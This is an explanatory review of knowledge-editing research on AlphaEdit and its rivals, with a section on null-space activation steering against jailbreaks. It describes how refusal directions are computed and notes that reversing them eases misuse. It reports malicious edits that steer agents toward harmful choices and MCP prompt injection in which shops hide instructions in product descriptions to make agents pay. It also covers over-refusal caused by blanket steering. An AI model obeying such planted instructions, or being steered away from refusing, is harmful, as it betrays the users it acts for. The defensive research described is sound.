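Suresh and Hariharan continued testing up to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, CounterFact efficacy was 49.02% for Llama 3, 49.22% for GPT-2 XL and 48.28% for GPT-J. Generalization and specificity were also near 50%, as they would be for models producing noise. At 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 97.83% for GPT-J and 69.35% for Llama 3, but was 48.48% for GPT-2 XL. Suresh and Hariharan had no explanation for the recovery.

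Their other tests cast doubt on the collapse at 5,000 edits. After that many edits, Llama 3 had F1 scores of 0.86 on sentiment and 0.52 on MMLU, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model producing noise could not score that high. A fault in the 5,000-edit CounterFact runs, or in how the code scored them, would explain both the drop and the recovery.

The task scores are better evidence that damage accumulates. Llama 3's MMLU score was 0.61 before editing and 0.60 after 3,000 edits, which agrees with the original paper. It then fell to 0.42 at 6,000 edits and 0.11 at 10,000. The score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell faster, from 0.54 to 0.16 in the first 1,000 edits. Yet its CounterFact efficacy was 97.45% after 2,000 edits, so a model can pass the editing test after losing most of its general ability.

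Suresh and Hariharan also used XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 scored 0.84 both before editing and after 5,000 edits, but 0.33 from 6,000 edits onwards. A model that treats every prompt alike would score about 0.33 if the test has equal numbers of both kinds of request and the score averages over the two. The drop therefore suggests that Llama 3 stopped distinguishing between them. The score doesn't show whether the model began complying with unsafe requests or refusing everything.

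*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a similar decline when AlphaEdit made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. The edits steadily rotated the directions in which the edited matrix acts most strongly, until their highest similarity score was below 0.3. General language ability collapsed at the same time.

Small leaks through the approximate null space could cause this kind of gradual damage. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) attributes these leaks to the finite sample of keys. *BetaEdit* (2026) adds a way to control the leakage and a null-space constraint that protects earlier edits. In its tests on GPT-J and Llama 3, that constraint kept several editing methods working through 10,000 edits without ruining the model. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that the decline is not inevitable.

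### Stricter scoring

Some critics argue that the benchmarks are too easy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods, though not AlphaEdit, on questions that a model had originally answered wrongly. When they scored the edited Llama 2 as an ordinary question-answering system, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% on standard editing tests.

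Two practices account for most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer while the model predicts the next one, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow. For example, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize but kept repeating his name. For MEMIT on Llama 3, success fell from 88.6% to 46.1% when the output continued until the model ended it.

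In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this stricter scoring to AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits to Llama 3. Its success rate on ZsRE was 64.50%, compared with 94.47% efficacy in the original paper. On CounterFact, efficacy remained high at 94.27%, but generalization was 39.90%, compared with 94.22% in the original paper. The extra 1,000 edits may explain part of the difference. Even so, making the new answer more probable than the old one is clearly much easier than getting the model to write it.

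### Fine-tuning as a baseline

Yang, Tang and colleagues argued at ICLR 2026 that fine-tuning looks weak in editing research because researchers set it up badly. In his conference slides, Yang (2026) cites the fine-tuning results in AlphaEdit and RLEdit, a later editor that Jiang and Fang co-authored, as examples.

Editing studies usually train a model on one fact until it learns it, then move on to the next and never return. When Yang, Tang and colleagues did this with 1,000 ZsRE facts on Llama 3, the model retained 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200. When they changed only this and went through the whole set several times, as in ordinary training, every group of 200 ended at 97% or higher. Training on small batches instead of single facts also reduced the damage to general abilities.

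They then looked for the best part of each model to train, trying 160 locations in Llama 3 alone. They compared the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with AlphaEdit and five other methods on 3,000 edits. General ability here means average accuracy on five benchmarks after the ZsRE edits, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | ZsRE success | CounterFact success | General ability | General ability before editing |
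|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 94.27 | 54.71 | 57.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 99.73 | 57.04 | 57.26 |
| Mistral 7B | AlphaEdit | 3.30 | 6.67 | 15.13 | 44.82 |
| Mistral 7B | LocFT-BF | 98.93 | 99.67 | 42.73 | 44.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 2.70 | 32.17 | 16.31 | 58.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LocFT-BF | 98.87 | 99.73 | 59.07 | 58.52 |

Strict scoring cannot explain AlphaEdit's failure on Mistral and Qwen, because general ability collapsed too. The Qwen result is surprising given the 99.80% efficacy on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and the setup may partly explain it. Yang, Tang and colleagues tuned AlphaEdit's batch size but otherwise kept the official settings, which came from experiments on other models. They also added an end-of-sequence token to every target answer. For LocFT-BF, by contrast, they chose the location separately for each model, using 1,000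 facts from ZsRE, one of the test datasets.

LocFT-BF goes through the facts several times, so it also needs all of them at once, whereas AlphaEdit needs only the keys of earlier edits. When new facts arrive later, Yang, Tang and colleagues propose retraining on the whole accumulated set, which they think takes little enough computation to be practical. On ZsRE, their method took 0.27 seconds per edit to Llama 3, compared with 12.31 for AlphaEdit.

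More importantly, the comparison does not measure specificity. Yang, Tang and colleagues replaced it with the general benchmarks, but a model can do well on those and still get neighbouring facts wrong. Fine-tuned models got neighbouring facts wrong in Meng and colleagues' original tests. The new results are strong evidence that fine-tuning inserts facts more reliably than AlphaEdit, but not that it does less damage to related facts.

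A stronger fine-tuning baseline existed before AlphaEdit. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that, with two small modifications, fine-tuning can match or beat specialized editors at inserting many facts at once. One modification is to train only on the tokens of the new answer, not the prompt before it.

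## Fang's other work on editing and model safety

AlphaEdit is one of several editors Fang has worked on, and at least two of the others beat it on some of the same tests. He has also helped apply the null-space projection to making models refuse harmful requests.

### Other editing methods

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, address the damage that builds up over many edits. Editing methods normally compute the target value for a new fact with the already edited model, so errors from earlier edits carry over into later ones. Their method, NSE, computes it with the original weights instead. It then changes only the weights of the neurons that respond most strongly to the new facts, and repeats the edit for any fact that misses its target. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 scored 96.14% on efficacy, 78.42% on generalization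 and 87.66% on specificity.

After the same number of edits, AlphaEdit's specificity was about 20 points lower than NSE's, though its generalization was about 16 points higher. The comparison is probably fair, because the two papers report identical CounterFact scores for the unedited model and for MEMIT. Most of NSE's specificity advantage comes from using the original weights. Without them, its specificity fell to 76.60% and its generalization rose to 91.18%, while removing the neuron selection changed almost nothing. Even without the original weights, NSE, which has no null-space projection, protected neighbouring facts better than AlphaEdit did.

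*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an editing method for long or free-form text, such as news, code and poetry. Most editing methods change the model's internal vector at a single token, and the effect of that change fades over a long answer. In tests on such text, AlphaEdit and MEMIT both got much worse once the target exceeded 30 tokens. AnyEdit splits the target into chunks and edits one token per chunk, so that each chunk prompts the model to produce the next. On UnKEBench, a benchmark of long answers, Llama 3 scored 92.96 for overlap with the target wording after AnyEdit, compared with 26.59 after AlphaEdit and 23.67 before any editing. These tests edited one item at a time, and the paper leaves long sequences of edits to future work.

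RLEdit belongs to a faster family of editors, which train a small second network (a hypernetwork) to turn a new fact into a weight change. A hypernetwork learns from one fixed version of the model, and typically fails after about 100 edits because those edits have changed the model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, with Fang as seventh of eight authors) uses reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. The reward rises when the model gives the new answer and keeps its recent edits and unrelated answers, and it falls as the weight changes get larger. After 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, RLEdit scored 89.42% on efficacy and AlphaEdit scored 86.83%. RLEdit took 0.22 seconds per edit, and AlphaEdit took 6.18. On Mistral 7B, RLEdit scored 71.12% and AlphaEdit 0.00%, which agrees with the failure on Mistral that Yang,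 Tang and colleagues found.

KGMET (2025) is another knowledge-editing method, and the ACL Anthology lists Fang as the fourth of its six authors. It uses a knowledge graph to guide each edit and orthogonality constraints to keep the edit from changing unrelated information. The reported gains are 5% to 17% on multi-hop questions, where AlphaEdit was weak.

### From weights to activations

In the AlphaEdit paper, Fang and colleagues suggested that the projection could improve a model's safety without degrading its other abilities. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), with Fang as fourth of nine authors, tried this in *AlphaSteer*, which they presented at ICLR 2026. AlphaSteer uses activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

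Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests, but a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the refusal, often succeeds. One defence uses a refusal direction. To find it, researchers record the activation at the last token of prompts that the model refuses and of prompts that it answers, and subtract the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. Adding the resulting vector $r$ to an activation $h$ pushes the model towards refusing:

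$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The same push applies to harmless prompts, which causes over-refusal. When Sheng and colleagues added $r$ to every prompt, every jailbreak they tried on Llama 3.1 failed, but the share of safe questions the model answered on XSTest fell from 92.4% to 4.0%.

Earlier methods limit this damage in two ways. Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote refine the vector so that it affects harmless prompts less. CAST adds it only when an activation looks similar enough to those of known malicious prompts. AlphaSteer instead learns a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

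$$h' = h + \lambda\Delta h$$

Ideally $\Delta h$ would be zero for every benign prompt and $r$ for every malicious one. Put the activations of sampled benign prompts in the columns of $H_b$ and those of malicious prompts in $H_m$. Sheng and colleagues build a projection matrix $P$ from $H_bH_b^T$, much as AlphaEdit builds one from preserved keys, and set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$. They then fit the malicious prompts by minimizing

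$$\|\tilde\Delta PH_m - R\|^2 + \alpha\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

Every column of $R$ is the same vector $r$, and $\alpha$ is a ridge weight. The solution is

$$\tilde\Delta = RH_m^TP\,(PH_mH_m^TP + \alpha P)^{+}$$

The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which is necessary because $P$ has removed some directions and the matrix in brackets has no ordinary inverse. Since the columns of $R$ are identical, the result simplifies. With $X = PH_m$ and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

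$$\Delta h = (w^Th)\,r, \qquad w = (XX^T + \alpha I)^{-1}X\mathbf{1}$$

AlphaSteer therefore always adds some multiple of the refusal direction, and the multiple $w^Th$ scores how malicious the prompt looks. It is close to 1 for malicious prompts that the regression fits well, and zero for the sampled benign prompts if the null space is exact. CAST is similar, but uses an on-off rule instead of a sliding scale.

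### Measured safety and usefulness

Sheng and colleagues tested three models on seven kinds of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful questions. The table shows the average percentage of attacks each model resisted, as judged by GPT-4o, and a utility score. This score averages four percentages: safe XSTest questions answered, win rate on an instruction-following test, and accuracy on two sets of maths problems. Circuit Breaker is another defence that works on activations.

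| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: resisted | Llama 3.1 8B: utility | Qwen2.5 7B: resisted | Qwen2.5 7B: utility | Gemma 2 9B: resisted | Gemma 2 9B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.00 | 67.1 | 20.57 | 77.6 | 24.69 | 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.00 | 29.1 | 100.00 | 19.7 | 99.37 | 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.94 | 64.0 | 47.09 | 63.9 | 43.94 | 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.83 | 59.3 | 80.31 | 53.5 | 42.06 | 59.2 |
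| CAST | 80.57 | 30.2 | 67.31 | 30.1 | 72.97 | 25.3 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.42 | 43.6 | 86.57 | 33.9 | 70.14 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.93 | 67.3 | 97.29 | 75.9 | 98.20 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer is slightly less resistant to attacks than steering every prompt, but it keeps nearly all of the model's usefulness. Its weakest result was on Llama 3.1, which resisted only 63% of attacks that disguise the request in a cipher. All three models refused slightly more safe questions, with the largest change on Gemma 2, where the share answered fell from 82.0% to 79.2%.

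CAST's low utility comes partly from maths, where it scored zero on both sets of problems for all three models, apparently because its rule misclassified them as malicious prompts. A defence that looks safe to use can therefore fail on kinds of harmless prompt that its designers didn't plan for, and AlphaSteer could too.

### Dependence on the benign sample

AlphaSteer's guarantee covers the benign prompts in the sample, just as AlphaEdit's covers the sampled keys. Suppose the benign activations are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the one malicious activation is $(1,0,1)$. The score can then depend only on the third coordinate, and it equals that coordinate divided by $1+\alpha$. A harmless prompt outside the sample with activation $(0,1,1)$ gets the same score as the malicious prompt and is steered just as strongly towards refusal. A malicious prompt with activation $(1,1,0)$ scores zero and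 gets no extra protection.

The null space is also approximate. AlphaSteer treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, whereas AlphaEdit uses a fixed threshold. Using a percentage always leaves room for steering, but it doesn't limit how strongly benign prompts use the directions available for steering. The sample includes only the last token of each prompt, so the equation doesn't constrain activations at other positions.

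AlphaSteer's guarantee is stronger than AlphaEdit's in one respect. If the score is exactly zero wherever AlphaSteer acts, neither the activations nor the answer changes. In tests on real prompts, the steering vectors were much smaller for benign prompts than for malicious ones, which supports a weaker version of this guarantee. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on reasoning models.

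Fang also co-authored NullSteer (CVPR 2026). It applies the idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Other groups have used null-space constraints in safety training (NSPO, ICLR 2026) and fine-tuning (GuardSpace, ICLR 2026).

### Safety risks from editing

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) recommends knowledge editing for quick repairs to specific unsafe knowledge between rounds of alignment training, which are much slower. The survey presents editing as a complement to that training, not a replacement.

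However, frequent repairs may themselves cause harm. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that sequential locate-then-edit updates can make a model less safe even when the new facts are harmless. This fits the drop in Llama 3's XSTest score after thousands of AlphaEdit edits. A loss of safety would also be expected because the key sample comes from Wikipedia, which contains few harmful requests and fewer refusals, so the projection is unlikely to protect the directions that refusing depends on.

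Adding keys from harmful prompts to the sample might help. Wang and colleagues instead estimate a safety direction in the model's activations and use it to constrain both the target values and the weight changes. On three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, this reduced unsafe responses to malicious questions, and the edits still worked.

Model editing can also be misused deliberately. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) applies editing to the ethical behaviour of AI agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions), and reports that the same techniques can steer an agent towards either benevolent or harmful choices. The edits can also shift the agent's moral decisions outside the edited scenario. That spread might be welcome to someone repairing a model, but by the usual standards of editing it is a failure of specificity, and it means that a few malicious edits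 could do broad damage.

Steering is just as reversible, and Sheng and colleagues warn that fitting their matrix to the opposite of the refusal direction would make a model easier to misuse.

In AlphaEdit's ethics statement, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that directly changing stored knowledge could introduce false or harmful information, and urge researchers to use "strict validation and oversight". The NSE and RLEdit papers contain nearly the same sentence, and the AnyEdit paper also mentions tampering with models. None of the four papers specifies which checks to use. This omission matters more as editing methods improve, because a malicious edit is harder to notice when the rest of the model behaves normally.

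### Fang's stated views on safety

Fang's clearest statements about safety are in two 2025 papers on newer kinds of AI system. In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model to reason can undo its safety training, an effect they call the "reasoning tax". They compared five models that accept images and reason before answering to the four base models from which they were built. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

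The size of the tax is unclear. The abstract gives a 37.44% higher success rate under attack, while the results section gives 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for the base models, a gap of 31.30 points. Judging by the harm ratings, the results section's figures are probably for harmful requests without a jailbreak. On one benchmark, the reasoning model R1-Onevision averaged 3.62 for these plain requests and its base model averaged 1.52. Under jailbreaks, the averages were 4.24 and 3.60. The loss was therefore mostly in refusing plain requests, since jailbreaks already worked well on the base model.

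The paper's claim that attacks on some topics succeed 25 times as often comes from one pair of models and one topic, illegal activity. The average increase on that topic was 3.79 times. The paper also lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on something other than reasoning, so fine-tuning in general may explain part of the tax.

Fang and colleagues see some hope in what they call self-correction, where a model reasons towards a harmful answer but then gives a safe one. They report this for 12.4%, 16.23% or 16.9% of unsafe reasoning in different parts of the paper. They call for topic-by-topic safety audits and ways to strengthen self-correction.

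*We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (2025), the other paper, is about agents that use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Fang and Zijun Yao are joint first authors. They and their colleagues argue that safety research has mostly treated the user as the attacker, whereas MCP brings in service providers who may profit from misleading an agent. For example, an online shop could hide instructions in its product descriptions to get an agent to pay for something.

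In a pilot experiment, they planted malicious instructions in the descriptions and responses of simulated services. All eight models were vulnerable to at least one kind of attack. Success rates for the simplest attack ranged from 10% (Doubao 1.5 Pro) to 67% (Qwen3-14B). Other models reliably detected that attack but missed some disguised versions. Having a second model rewrite each response before it reached the agent reduced the harm but sometimes removed useful information too.

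Fang and colleagues argue that stronger models will not solve the problem by themselves, because agents face more complicated interactions than chatbots do and must recognize malicious intentions that are harder to see. Their own results give the opposing view some support. For all six kinds of attack, the success rate was lower against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o-mini, and lower against Qwen3-32B than against Qwen3-14B. But one attack still succeeded against Qwen3-32B 49% of the time.

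On governance, they propose a global auditing standard that would grade each service on its resistance to attack, the origin of its data and its openness about how it works. New services would start in a restricted environment and earn full certification through repeated testing. They also want companies and countries to share reports of new attacks. They see responsibility as divided among developers, service providers, regulators and users. Neither paper discusses long-term risks from AI, such as loss of human control.
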